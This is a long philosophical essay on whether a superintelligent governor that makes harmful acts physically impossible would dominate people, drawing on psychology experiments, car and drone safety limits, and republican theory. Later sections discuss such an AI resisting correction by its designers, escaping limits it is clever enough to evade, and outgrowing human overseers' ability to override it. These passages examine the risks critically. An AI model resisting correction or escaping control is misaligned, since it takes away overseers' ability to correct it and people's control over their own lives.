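The Sysop's advantage shrinks once people know about it, for a reason Lewis could have given. An owner who knows that the laser won't burn the house can't seriously try to burn it, and shows no restraint by leaving the laser off. Persson and Savulescu's first version of the locked room also depends on ignorance, because the lock leaves the decision to stay unaffected only if the person doesn't know about it. A governor could preserve more moral choices by hiding the limits it imposes, but it would then be deceiving people,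 as Rousseau's tutor did.

Persson and Savulescu describe another version of the room, in which someone wants to stay and so hasn't checked whether the door is locked. That person stays freely whether or not it is locked. Likewise, someone who has no wish to burn down houses can leave the laser off because burning houses is wrong, whether or not the laser would have worked. The people who lose a moral choice are mostly those who feel tempted, and some of them would be glad to lose it.

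### Laws that nobody can break

Legal scholars have discussed the same loss in more ordinary settings. Roger Brownsword, from whom Lucy took the term "technological management", distinguishes telling people that an act is wrong, telling them it is against their interests, and making it impossible. The first appeals to conscience and the second to prudence, but the third doesn't appeal to any motive. He worries that if a society relied heavily on the third, people would have little chance to do the right thing because it is right. If a shop's doors won't open for anyone carrying unpaid goods, honest customers and would-be thieves all pay and leave in the same way.

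The honest customers can still be honest for good reasons, as in Frankfurt's example, but they lack practice. A driver whose car has never started when they had been drinking may not have learned to hand over the keys, and may one day borrow an older car that does start. In the newspaper column *When preventing crime stunts moral growth*, Rich asks whether the law should take this choice away from drivers.

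In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich also describes an opposite effect, in which people may come to think of a practically impossible act as simply "not done" and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. He calls this a benefit when the act is really harmful. But the same process could produce citizens who follow trivial rules without thinking about them, so he wants governments to be especially sure that society condemns whatever they make impossible.

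A bad law is much more dangerous when nobody can break it. In 1955 Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat to a white passenger on a bus in Montgomery, Alabama. The police arrested her, and black residents boycotted the buses for more than a year. Suppose the bus company had instead installed seats that folded up under black passengers whenever a white passenger was standing. Parks could not have refused to stand, and the police would have had no reason to arrest her. People could still have boycotted the buses, but there would have been no arrest to set the boycott off.

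Civil disobedience is partly a way of sending a message. Protesters break a law openly and accept the punishment, which shows that they are serious. Under perfect prevention, they could try to break the law and fail in public, perhaps in large numbers, and that might embarrass the governor. But they wouldn't be risking prison, so they might persuade fewer people. They could also break a different law, if the governor had left any that could be broken.

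Other people break unjust laws in secret to help someone. Those who hid runaway slaves in the United States before the Civil War mainly wanted them to escape. If nobody had been able to break the law, those slaves would have stayed enslaved while others argued about slavery. Freedom of speech can't make up for this loss, at least not in time to help the people enslaved.

It may also be hard to challenge a perfectly enforced law in court. People on trial under an unjust law can argue that the law is invalid, but a device that stops them from breaking it also prevents the trial. Rich thinks American courts would almost certainly give no relief to someone who complained that they couldn't commit a crime. To deal with devices that wrongly block lawful acts, he suggests that they keep a meaningful record of their decisions and that people have a real chance to challenge the technology. The same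 measures might help opponents of a bad law show its effects.

Rich warns that making crimes impossible could stifle debate about the underlying law. But he thinks citizens put up with some foolish laws only because they expect patchy enforcement, and that making the conduct impossible could provoke strong political resistance. Perfect prevention might then get rid of a foolish law sooner, as happened with the seat-belt device in the 1970s. However, American drivers had plenty of votes, while few black residents of Montgomery could vote at all. Perfect enforcement probably helps expose laws that annoy the majority but does little to expose laws that oppress a minority.

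### Blocking only the worst

Persson and Savulescu's best reply is that the God Machine would block very little. People could still lie, steal, break promises and abandon their friends, so they would have plenty of chances to choose well and to learn from choosing badly. Persson and Savulescu cite Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov against the idea that people need the gravest evils too. Ivan tells his brother about a couple who systematically abuse their small daughter, and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much".

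In their original article, Savulescu and Persson weighed the lost freedom against the absence of victims. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a 2014 review, quotes their view that any loss "would be outweighed". It also quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, and another writer, Bronstein, who doubts the trade is worth it.

The case for prevention is stronger if it counts the victim's freedom as well as the offender's. Murder also takes away the victim's freedom to do wrong. Someone murdered at thirty may lose fifty years of decisions, including all the chances they would have had to be brave, spiteful or forgiving. Preventing the murder takes one option from the murderer, who would probably have gone to prison and lost many others. Rich counts sparing the offender that loss among the benefits of preventing crime, along with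 sparing the offender's family.

Harris could reply that a murder takes freedom from one person, while the machine takes an option from everybody. This is true, but almost nobody would have used that option, and people would be much less likely to lose all their other options by being murdered.

How much moral practice people lose, and how serious Brownsword's worry is, therefore depend on how much the governor blocks. Blocking murder would take away little practice, because few people learn to be honest or generous by deciding not to murder anyone. Blocking all lies would take away much more, since people practise honesty every day. For civil disobedience, what the rules forbid matters more than how many there are. A single rule segregating bus seats could do great damage, while a hundred rules against torture would give nobody a reason to protest.

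Some losses occur however little is blocked. People who know about the limit and feel tempted can no longer choose to refrain from the blocked act. Blocking an act also prevents the rare rescue that requires it. Domination doesn't depend on how much is blocked, since a God Machine that stopped one murder a century would still monitor everyone's thoughts.

It would also be hard to keep blocking only the worst acts. Persson and Savulescu say that if a borderline act becomes frequent, the case for adding it to the forbidden list grows stronger. Once murder, torture and rape had disappeared, savage beatings would be the worst thing anyone did, and once those were blocked too, perhaps cruel insults would be. Each addition might seem as reasonable as the one before, until the governor had built Lewis's world, where the air does not carry insults.

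The list of acts that are always allowed is supposed to prevent this, but Harris doubts that a machine able to think for itself would stick to its instructions. He imagines it concluding that seeing beautiful things leads people into temptation, and arranging for all future children to be born blind, never knowing what they were missing.

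## Do people resent a limit less when it comes from a thing than from a person?

Harris's blind children would not resent the machine, because they would not know what it had taken from them. Rousseau made a bolder claim, that people who do notice a limit put up with natural necessity and rebel only against ill will, but his evidence was a few stories about cakes and snow. Psychologists call this rebellion reactance, the urge to resist a restriction or recover an option that one feels one has lost. In an early experiment, published in 1966, people choosing a record as a gift rated a particular record as much more desirable after learning that they couldn't have it.

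A mountain differs from a jailer in two ways. Nobody put it there to stop people, and pleading won't move it. Rousseau's examples usually have both features, so they can't show which one makes people patient, but experiments can vary one while holding the other constant.

### When chance takes the place of a person

The simplest way to remove a person's will from a decision is to leave it to a random device. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing, so a player who cared only about money would accept any share, but many people turn down small ones. *When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) compared offers from other participants with offers that a computer made at random. People accepted unequal splits more often when they came from the computer. Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) also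 found that people turned down low offers from human partners more often than identical offers from a computer.

These results fit Rousseau, although a low offer isn't much like a wall. The players can refuse it, and refusing punishes a greedy proposer but would be an empty gesture towards a random number. People may have accepted the computer's offers only because they had nobody to punish. (That is arguably part of what Rousseau meant, since the farmer in a flood has nobody to blame.)

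Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested something closer to a real limit in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One player, the agent, held 120 points and could pass any number of them to another player, the principal, who received twice that number. Before the agent decided, the principal could impose a minimum, such as 10 points. The minimum forced the stingiest agents to give something, but many agents who might have given far more than 10 points gave less once the principal had imposed it, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. This reaction largely disappeared when the experimenters, rather than the principal, set the same minimum, so the agents minded the limit mainly when the person who gained from it had chosen it.

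The effect may be small, however. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) ran the experiment four more times, with 476 subjects and low or medium minimums, and their results largely conflicted with the original. Agents held back somewhat when the principal imposed a minimum, but usually not enough to leave the principal worse off. If people hardly resent a minimum that the principal chose, taking the choice away from the principal can't reduce their resentment much. The outside minimum also wasn't really impersonal, since the experimenters had picked it and the agents presumably knew that.

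Other experiments measure how much better the odds must be for people to let someone else decide their payoff. *Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2018) reviews this work and reports that people demand better odds from a human partner than from a random device. The most useful of these experiments for testing Rousseau is by Butler and Miller (2016), who varied how far the partner could act intentionally. People demanded the best odds from partners who knew the consequences of their choices. They treated partners who knew neither the consequences nor their own preferences exactly like the random device, which suggests that people object to another person's intentions rather than to human involvement itself.

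(One result doesn't fit this neatly. People demanded even less from partners who had preferences but couldn't foresee the consequences than they did from the device. Butler and Miller suggest that people also take account of how competent their partner is.)

### What people will pay to keep others out

Neri and Rommeswinkel studied why people like to decide for themselves. Making a decision gives someone control over their own outcome, which the researchers call freedom, and sometimes control over another person's, which they call power. It also protects them from interference, which the researchers define as the influence of other players' preferences on one's own outcome. This definition is narrower than the philosophers', but it keeps Rousseau's distinction between persons and things because it excludes the influence of chance.

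They measure interference with mutual information, which Critch used to measure leaks across a boundary. Suppose one player's payoff depends on which of two cards comes up, and another player, who is equally likely to prefer either card, picks the one they prefer. Learning that preference raises the estimated probability of the preferred card from ½ to 1, so the interference is log₂(1 ÷ ½), or one bit. If a coin flip picks the card instead, no player's preference affects the outcome, so the interference is zero, although the outcome is just as uncertain.

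In the experiment at the University of Cologne, 244 students played a card game in pairs. One member of each pair bid for the right to choose a card. In one round, one card would give the bidder 100 points and the other 30. A bidder who won could see which card gave 100 and take it. If the bidder lost, the other player chose whichever card suited them, without knowing which one suited the bidder. The bidder then had an even chance of 100 or 30, an average of 65. For a bidder indifferent to risk, the right to choose was therefore worth 100 − 65 = 35 points.

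Students valued the right to decide more than this kind of calculation could explain. The researchers separately measured each student's attitude to risk by offering choices between sure sums and lotteries with even odds. After adjusting for those attitudes, they found that students still placed an extra value on deciding, equal to about 20% of the gap between the best and worst payoffs. With a gap of 70 points, that is 14 points, or a little over one euro.

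To find out why people bid for the right to choose, the researchers changed what the winner got. In some rounds the other player received 70 points whichever card the bidder took, so the bidder had no power over them. This made no significant difference to the bids. In another version of the game, the winner found only one card, which always paid the higher amount, so winning gave them no choice and only kept the other player from choosing. Bids were significantly higher in this version than in the original in most rounds. The researchers concluded that a dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the treatment and on how they set up the model.

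Bidders who lost the auction faced an even gamble, just as they did in the lotteries, so the extra value is roughly how much more people would pay to avoid a gamble settled by another person than one settled by a machine. They would pay this even though the other player could not have meant them any harm. This goes further than Rousseau, who thought that people rebel against ill will. It is also hard to reconcile with Butler and Miller's blind partners, whom nobody minded. Perhaps the difference is that the other player in Cologne was at least pursuing a preference of their own, and the bidder's payoff depended on it.

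The comparison isn't perfect, because an auction and a list of lotteries are different tasks, and some students may have bid too high. The general finding that people value making decisions for its own sake is better supported. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013) reports it for a large majority of subjects. In *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship*, Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019) found that 20% of their subjects rejected interference for some reason besides affecting the outcome.

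Even if the dislike is real, these experiments measure it at a price of about a euro, among people who chose to take part and expected to go home afterwards. The owner of a laser that never burns a house might care much more about who set that limit, or might never think about it.

### A limit with no way out

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that how much a law annoys people depends a great deal on whether it is certain to take effect or only likely to. This suggests that people don't mainly mind that somebody chose the limit, since somebody chose it in both cases. The researchers started from a conflict between research on reactance, which predicts that people will want a thing more once it is forbidden, and research on rationalisation, which predicts that they will talk themselves into liking whatever happens to them. They suspected that people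 rationalise a restriction if they can't escape it, but fight it if they might be able to.

In one study, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. The other two groups also read that the government had decided to lower the limits. One of them read that the law would definitely take effect, and the other that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who thought the change was certain liked the idea more than those who had read only about safety, and students who thought it was merely likely liked it less. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often.

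The students might instead have inferred that a law certain to pass was a good one, since it must have met little opposition. To test this, the researchers told 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, in either the United States or India. Both versions gave the same hints about how popular the ban was. When the ban was certain, people who read that it would apply in the United States said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than it did to those who read about India. When the ban was only likely, they said that it mattered more. It made almost no difference whether the ban had a "quite small" or a "reasonable" chance of failing, so even a small chance of failure was enough to keep people wanting to use their phones.

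In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that if she can't do anything about a restriction, "there's really no point in hitting my head against the wall", but if she has a chance of beating it, it makes sense for her brain to make her want what is restricted more, so that she will fight. Emile's tutor expected the boy to treat the wall of bronze in almost exactly this way.

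The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The groups had about 25 people each in the first study and 32 in the second, and one of the main results in the first narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants gave their opinions soon after reading about a law, and none had to live under one. Laurin and her co-authors also doubt that people would rationalise anything at all. They expect that if the American government announced it would arrange all marriages, certainty would not make the policy popular.

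A follow-up, *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), found that attention also matters. People reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's guess that hiding the interface would reduce frustration with the Sysop.

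All the restrictions in the 2012 studies came from a government. A law that is certain to pass is as much the product of somebody's will as one that will probably pass, so certainty made people more patient with a limit without making the limit more impersonal. This weakens Rousseau's explanation but supports his method. He thought the boy would stop pushing against the wall because he saw no will behind it, but the boy might stop simply because the wall didn't move. In that case, a governor wouldn't have to pretend that its rules were laws of nature. It could say that it had written them, and people would still get used to them as long as they were sure it would never give way.

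Republicans, however, complain most about limits that nobody can influence. Laurin and her co-authors apply their findings to the Middle Eastern uprisings then under way. They suggest that citizens rationalise what a regime does while it seems permanent, and become angry when they learn that similar regimes have fallen. The regime's power over them has not grown when they become angry, and has probably shrunk, but somebody who measured domination by resentment would conclude that domination had suddenly increased. A slave can have a master without feeling oppressed. Similarly, a population may be content because it is well governed or because it has given up hope, and a survey of how people feel about the rules wouldn't distinguish the two.

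The same finding is awkward for democracies. A vote on a rule gives its opponents a chance of defeating it, and by Laurin's account they will then mind the rule more than if they had no vote. So people under a Sysop that listened to objections might complain more than people under one that ignored objections, even though they would have more control over their Sysop.

A proper test of Rousseau's claim would keep the certainty of the limit fixed and vary only its origin. Researchers could tell two groups that a laser will never burn a distant house, explain to one that optics prevents it and to the other that a governor does, and then ask how much they mind. None of the experiments described here does quite this. A convincing version would also be hard to run, because a laboratory can't impose an inescapable man-made limit. Participants know that a researcher designed the rules and that they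 can leave.

### When software does the watching

People see software as something between a person and a thing, so it is unclear how they would feel about a limit it enforced. The closest experiments concern surveillance, and their results conflict.

Schlund and Zitek (2024) found in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* that people resent monitoring by an algorithm more than monitoring by a person. In one of their four experiments, 157 students met on Zoom in small groups to think of themes for a theme park, while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly watched them. The feed was a Zoom account that the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group got a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone inventing attractions for the park. Those under the supposed AI came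 up with about six ideas on average, compared with more than eight for those under the assistant, and were much more likely to criticise the monitoring afterwards.

In that experiment, the human assistant had spoken to the students, while the AI had sent text. A second experiment with 117 people removed this difference and kept both watchers in the meeting throughout. The results pointed the same way, but the gaps were smaller. People also felt less autonomous under the AI, which statistically explained why they criticized more but not why they produced fewer ideas. They may have produced fewer because the AI distracted or discouraged them, rather than to resist it.

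Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, had reached the opposite conclusion from five experiments with 3,499 participants. In one, 117 students chose whether an app that tracked them during a test would be run by an algorithm alone or also involve a human analyst. Nearly four in five chose the algorithm alone. In another, 215 business students compared two job offers from companies that made staff wear badges to record their social interactions. They were more likely to accept the job where an algorithm controlled the badge, and said they would worry less about what people thought of them there.

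The table gives the main results. On the seven-point scales, a higher number means more of whatever the question measured.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlund and Zitek: 107 people recalling both kinds of monitoring | Wish to resist, 1 to 7 | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| 157 students inventing a theme park | Share who criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
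| Repetition with 117 people | Share who criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| 422 people imagining a call-centre job with monitoring to evaluate them | Intention to quit, 1 to 7 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| 392 people imagining the same job with monitoring to give them feedback | Intention to quit, 1 to 7 | 4.34 | 4.55 |
| Raveendhran and Fast: 117 students choosing an app | Share who chose it | 79.4% | 20.6% |
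| 215 business students with two job offers | Likelihood of accepting, 1 to 7 | 3.54 | 2.66 |

The call-centre results suggest one way to reconcile the two papers. When the employer used the monitoring to evaluate people, they felt less autonomous under an algorithm than under a person. They were also slightly more likely to want to quit, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. When the employer used the monitoring only to give feedback, neither difference was significant. Schlund and Zitek think that people worry about an algorithm misreading them when something depends on the result, and that the earlier studies mostly concerned feedback. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a further experiment by Raveendhran and Fast, the employer sometimes used the tracking to make decisions about staff, and people still preferred the algorithm.

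The two teams also made slightly different comparisons. Raveendhran and Fast's apps and badges collected the same data either way, and the only difference was whether a person would see it too. In Schlund and Zitek's study, either a person or a machine watched the students, so the alternative to the machine was a person who might understand. Someone can reasonably want as few people as possible to look at their data and still want a person rather than a program to decide what it means.

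People therefore seem to dislike human watchers because humans form opinions of them, and algorithms because they think algorithms can't take circumstances into account. One student in Schlund and Zitek's experiment said that the AI alert had gone off while people were just trying to think. More recent work also stresses this second complaint. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) analysed three rounds of survey answers from 435 Europeans who do piecework online. It argues that whether workers comply with algorithmic surveillance depends heavily on "decontextualization", roughly the loss of the circumstances that explain what someone did. The survey can't establish cause and effect, but its participants had real experience of the work.

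A superintelligence might escape both complaints if it understood people's circumstances perfectly and didn't look down on anyone, but it might attract both if people came to think of it as somebody who knew them well and was judging them. The experiments can't settle this, because the participants were reacting to ordinary software, and often only to a description of it.

The business students preferred algorithms, but on average they rated both jobs below the middle of the scale. When Raveendhran and Fast repeated the experiment and added a company that didn't monitor anyone, people preferred that company to both of the others.

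### Three limits on cars and drones

The American seat-belt interlock is a better test than surveillance because it physically kept a car from starting until everyone in front had buckled up. Most cars of the 1974 model year had one. The seat sensors couldn't tell a passenger from a dog or a heavy bag of groceries, so drivers sometimes had to buckle in their shopping.

The device partly worked. Leon Robertson, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, organised roadside counts and found that belt use was about twice as high in these cars as in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a warning light. But around four in ten drivers of the new cars still weren't wearing a belt, so they must have disconnected the interlock or got around it, for example by fastening the belt behind their backs.

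When Congress ended the requirement in October 1974, it also barred regulators from requiring a warning buzzer longer than eight seconds. In 2012 it removed the buzzer limit and made it easier for carmakers to offer interlocks voluntarily, but regulators still cannot require them.

Americans came to accept an order to wear a belt more readily than they accepted the interlock, the opposite of what Rousseau's theory would predict. New York made belts compulsory in 1984, nearly every other state followed, and most drivers now buckle up. The comparison is rough, since by the 1980s people had heard a lot more about how belts save lives, and a driver who disliked the law could ignore it on a quiet road. Still, it suggests that a limit doesn't feel impersonal merely because a machine enforces it. Drivers knew that the previous year's cars had started without an interlock and that officials in Washington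 were responsible for the change. By Laurin's account, they had good reason to resist, because they used their cars constantly and could bypass the device or vote against the politicians who supported it.

European legislators were more cautious about speed. Under the European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019, new models have needed "intelligent speed assistance" since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024. The system uses a camera, a digital map or both to work out the speed limit. If the driver goes too fast, it may beep, vibrate, push back against the driver's foot or reduce the power, depending on the carmaker's choice. Drivers can always override it by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off until they next start the car.

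It is therefore closer to a repeated command than to a car that cannot exceed the limit. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, had wanted something stronger and criticised the decision to let carmakers meet the rule with beeps. Many drivers find even the beeps excessive and complain that the system misreads signs and beeps at them when they are within the limit. Several carmakers have added a shortcut for turning it off. Unlike the interlock, the rule has survived complaints, probably because it stops nobody from driving and people who can silence a device in a few seconds have less reason to campaign against it.

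Drivers put up with speed assistance largely by turning it off, which is very easy to do. A driver who does this at the start of every trip is showing reactance, though not of a kind that worries legislators. Drivers' tolerance of the limit is therefore not the counterexample to Laurin's theory that it might seem to be.

DJI, the Chinese firm that makes most of the world's consumer drones, imposed the third limit and later chose to remove it. For about a decade, its drones would not take off in certain places, such as around major airports, unless the pilot first got the zone unlocked. No American law required this. In January 2025 DJI replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings, after making a similar change in several European countries the year before. Pilots entering restricted airspace now see a message in the app, which they can dismiss and keep flying.

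DJI said the change was in line with regulators' principle that a drone's operator is responsible for flying it legally. It also said that having to request an unlock had delayed people who had permission to fly, including rescue services. This is the same problem as that of the family in the burning house, and similar mistakes caused much of the irritation with the interlock and the speed warnings. The interlock required a seat belt for a bag of groceries, and the speed warnings beeped at drivers who were obeying the limit. Some of the resentment of built-in limits therefore comes from bad design, and a more intelligent governor could avoid it.

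Critics thought DJI had gone too far in replacing automatic flight blocks with warnings. Brendan Schulman, the company's former head of policy, called it a remarkable shift in safety strategy and warned that the blocks had done much to keep drones away from airports. A few days before the change, a drone had punched a hole in the wing of a plane fighting wildfires in Los Angeles. Flying into restricted airspace without permission is still illegal, but DJI drones can now take off near big airports where they were once blocked, so the safety of passengers overhead depends on pilots reading the warning.

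## What would free such limits from the charge of domination?

DJI imposed and removed its flight blocks without asking pilots. The company still had little power over anyone, because pilots who disliked the blocks could buy another make of drone, whereas people governed by a Sysop could not switch to another one. The republican charge is that such a governor dominates people because they don't control its power to rearrange their world, even if it behaves well. The charge might not hold if people could write the rules, challenge them, leave, or outlast the governor, or if the governor could not change the rules.

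### Writing the rules

Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them, insofar as they share equally in controlling those in power. A limit built into matter could presumably pass the same test. If the people in a street vote to fit all their lasers with a part that protects houses, they have no master, much as Rousseau's citizens had none when they obeyed the general will. Someone who voted against the part has lost an option but had as much say as anyone else.

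Voting works less well for the first rules, because somebody must already have decided who votes and on what. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Living constitutions*, a proposal for how a country could write the principles its own AI model follows. Citing the political theorist Jon Elster, they point out that the authority needed to approve a founding can't exist before the founding. They don't think this makes foundings illegitimate, but they want the designers to be open about who they are and who appointed them.

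The Sysop's subjects would have had no vote, because in 2001 Yudkowsky left the decision to the AI. His later plan gave people a kind of authorship. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, then act where those extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough.

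Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not his "volition", Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

This plan fixes one problem with the Sysop: the programmers no longer choose the values. Yudkowsky insists that they deserve no more say than anyone else, and he sees an advantage in humanity never handing its destiny to "an external god". The plan is also cautious, because it requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. The AI could prevent house fires on a weaker consensus than it would need to redesign houses.

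But people don't control the result. In Simpson's story about the drinks cabinet, the friend holds the key because the drinker asked him to. Here the AI acts on its calculation that people would have asked, though nobody has. The calculation doesn't work like a vote either, since a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky thinks that humans shouldn't treat each other this way. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of meddling for others' own good. He thinks an AI needs different precautions because it wouldn't share those faults. Its guesses may well be better than a friend's for that reason, but better guesses wouldn't give Fred any more control.

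### Challenging the rules

Authorship also fades with time, because people born later wrote nothing. They need some way to change what they have inherited.

Yudkowsky thought his plan would automatically let people change the rules. "If we scream, the rules change", he wrote, and if the AI predicts that people will scream later, the rules change now. If people turned out not to want the system, it would replace itself or shut down. But the AI also decides which objections count, since it may overrule a wish that it expects people to regret. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough for their votes to match their volitions, so people would gain control only once they could be expected to decide sensibly.

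People can't challenge a rule unless they know what it is. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI could make new rules faster than humans could learn them, and that rules adapting in real time would amount to an "exercise of arbitrary power" instead of law. The draft laser rule that weighed expected injuries comes close to this because, although its wording would never change, what an owner could do would change whenever somebody walked behind the wall.

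Published rules and a formal right to overturn them may not be enough to prevent domination. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligence with a limited job, such as checking that states keep a treaty. Human institutions have the right to suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost even assumes that it is trying to do its job, and still concludes that it would dominate people. They need the practical capacity to override it as well as the right.

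Central bankers know more about money than legislators do, but legislators with a few economists on their staff can see whether inflation is on target. They can also question the people who run the bank and replace them. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work. With a superintelligence, Rost argues, all the checks depend on legislators' ability to judge how well it is doing, so they fail together. Legislators couldn't follow its explanations or tell whether a bad year was its fault, and they might not be able to dismiss it. Better research tools might reveal hidden reasoning, but they wouldn't help with reasoning that no human could follow even if every step were visible.

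This argument is convincing about running an economy but less so about the laser. People can see that no house has burned for ten years, or that a rescuer's laser failed and a family died, without following a superintelligence's reasoning. Rost suggests that such a system should work only where people can judge the results. But a Sysop would also run the instruments people used to judge them.

People also need to be able to act on what they notice. In 2012, twelve national parliaments in the European Union formally objected to a proposed law on the right to collective action, which forced the European Commission to review it. The rules allowed the Commission to go ahead anyway. It withdrew the proposal, but cited a lack of support among member governments as the reason. Atkins advises opponents of the Sysop to persuade it to remove itself, which gives them even less power than those parliaments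 had.

Rost also expects people to give their control away. A legislature sees the AI do one job well and hands it another. Each transfer is democratic, but after enough of them the legislature has little left to decide.

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued in public about handing authority to AI. In Axios, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI should take over life-critical decisions, though he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. In Newsweek, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang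 of Meta objected to any "handover" of society to AI and that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual one a "terrible idea". Anthropic said that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its story. Amodei's distinction is sensible, but built-in prevention can be either a task, such as stopping one laser, or a large part of governing, such as stopping every laser in the Solar System.

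### Tying the governor's hands

If people can't control the governor, perhaps its design can limit it. A governor that can't change its rules can't add one on a whim or rewrite them to take revenge on a critic.

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes such a machine. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps by as much as humans exceed apes, and would watch the whole world and control a huge force of robots. It would protect people from themselves and their technology while they worked out how to build something better. Its designers would give it a strong inhibition against changing its own goals.

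Goertzel saw no reason why the machine would want to alter its goals, since he took the saying that power corrupts to be about human psychology. He was more worried that the designers might make a mistake and the machine wouldn't let them correct it. He called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". As a partial remedy, he proposed giving the machine another goal, to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its instructions. He admitted that it might misunderstand that goal too.

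It is also unclear what could hold a superintelligence to its rules. Rost considers why one would accept limits that it is clever enough to escape. It might value the limits, but then everything still depends on its values. Engineers might build limits that no intelligence could escape, though nobody has shown how. A machine that isn't clever enough to escape would not be the kind that people were worried about. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence would accept limits because it saw that it could govern better with people's trust.

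A weaker form of binding allows rules to become more permissive but never stricter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses such a "ratchet" for limits built into computer hardware. Users then needn't fear that the next update will contain abusive demands, but nobody can force them to fix a security flaw.

Under a ratchet that lets limits on lasers be loosened but never tightened, Hayek's religious sect could not add its Sunday rule, but nobody could close the gap that lets a hundred weak beams burn through a wall together. Loosening can also do harm, because each new permitted use may remove some of the protection the limits give a neighbour's wall, and the neighbour could never get it back.

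### Leaving the Sysop

A landlord has less power over tenants who can easily move out. Fehlinger applied this idea to the Sysop in March 2001, in reply to Yudkowsky's Standing Challenge. He asked whether someone could take direct control of their own computronium by starting a separate universe and leaving the Sysop and everyone else "irrevocably behind". He then asked whether two friends could go together, and whether all the Sysop's clients could unanimously decide to leave it.

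In his reply, Yudkowsky discussed leaving only in an extreme case. If a catastrophe broke the whole arrangement, which he considered totally implausible, people could leave in a lifeboat without the Sysop. He wrote that torture and child abuse might then return to the universe, but that the alternative in this scenario was extinction.

Yudkowsky had explained his view of ordinary departures more clearly in a message sent thirteen minutes earlier. Corwin had asked why he couldn't just run away from the Sysop's space, and Yudkowsky asked what he would use for a starship. The ship would have to be made of SysopMatter, like nearly everything else in the Solar System, and so would anything the travellers built at Centauri. Leavers would therefore take the Sysop with them and still be policed by it.

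Letting people leave the Sysop's control completely would bring back the harms it was supposed to prevent. Someone who wanted to torture people could leave, create new people and torture them. Even if everyone agreed to leave, which makes Fehlinger's third question seem the easiest, their decision would bind people who don't exist yet. The leavers' children, and any minds they later created, would have no Sysop to protect them and would never have agreed to that.

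Attacks from outside are less of a problem for exit, because the governor could let people go and apply its rules to whatever came back, including laser beams. To deal with torture, it could let people leave on condition that everyone born or created in the new settlement could leave too, and keep a door back to safety open there so that a torturer couldn't hold victims. But the governor would need enough power in every settlement to stop people from blocking the door. Worley, who compared life under the Sysop to a cage, would probably still consider this a cage, though a much larger one.

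That might still be a great improvement, because a governor that controls only one point of access does not have the final say over everything people do, and those who dislike its other rules could go elsewhere.

Exit would do less for the people who stayed. Landlords treat tenants well partly because an empty flat earns no rent, but a Sysop wouldn't need rent and would lose nothing if half of humanity left. Staying also wouldn't show that people accepted the rules, because most would have other strong reasons to stay. Parents, for example, might not want to bring up children in an unprotected settlement around another star.

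### A governor with an end date

Fehlinger mentioned another option, programming the Sysop to stop once its clients had reached a certain level of development. Goertzel required his Nanny to give up control within 200 years, a number he admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

Rome did something similar with its dictators. In an emergency the Senate could have a man appointed with full authority, but for no more than six months, and he had to preserve the existing constitution. In 458 BC Cincinnatus won his war in sixteen days and resigned at once.

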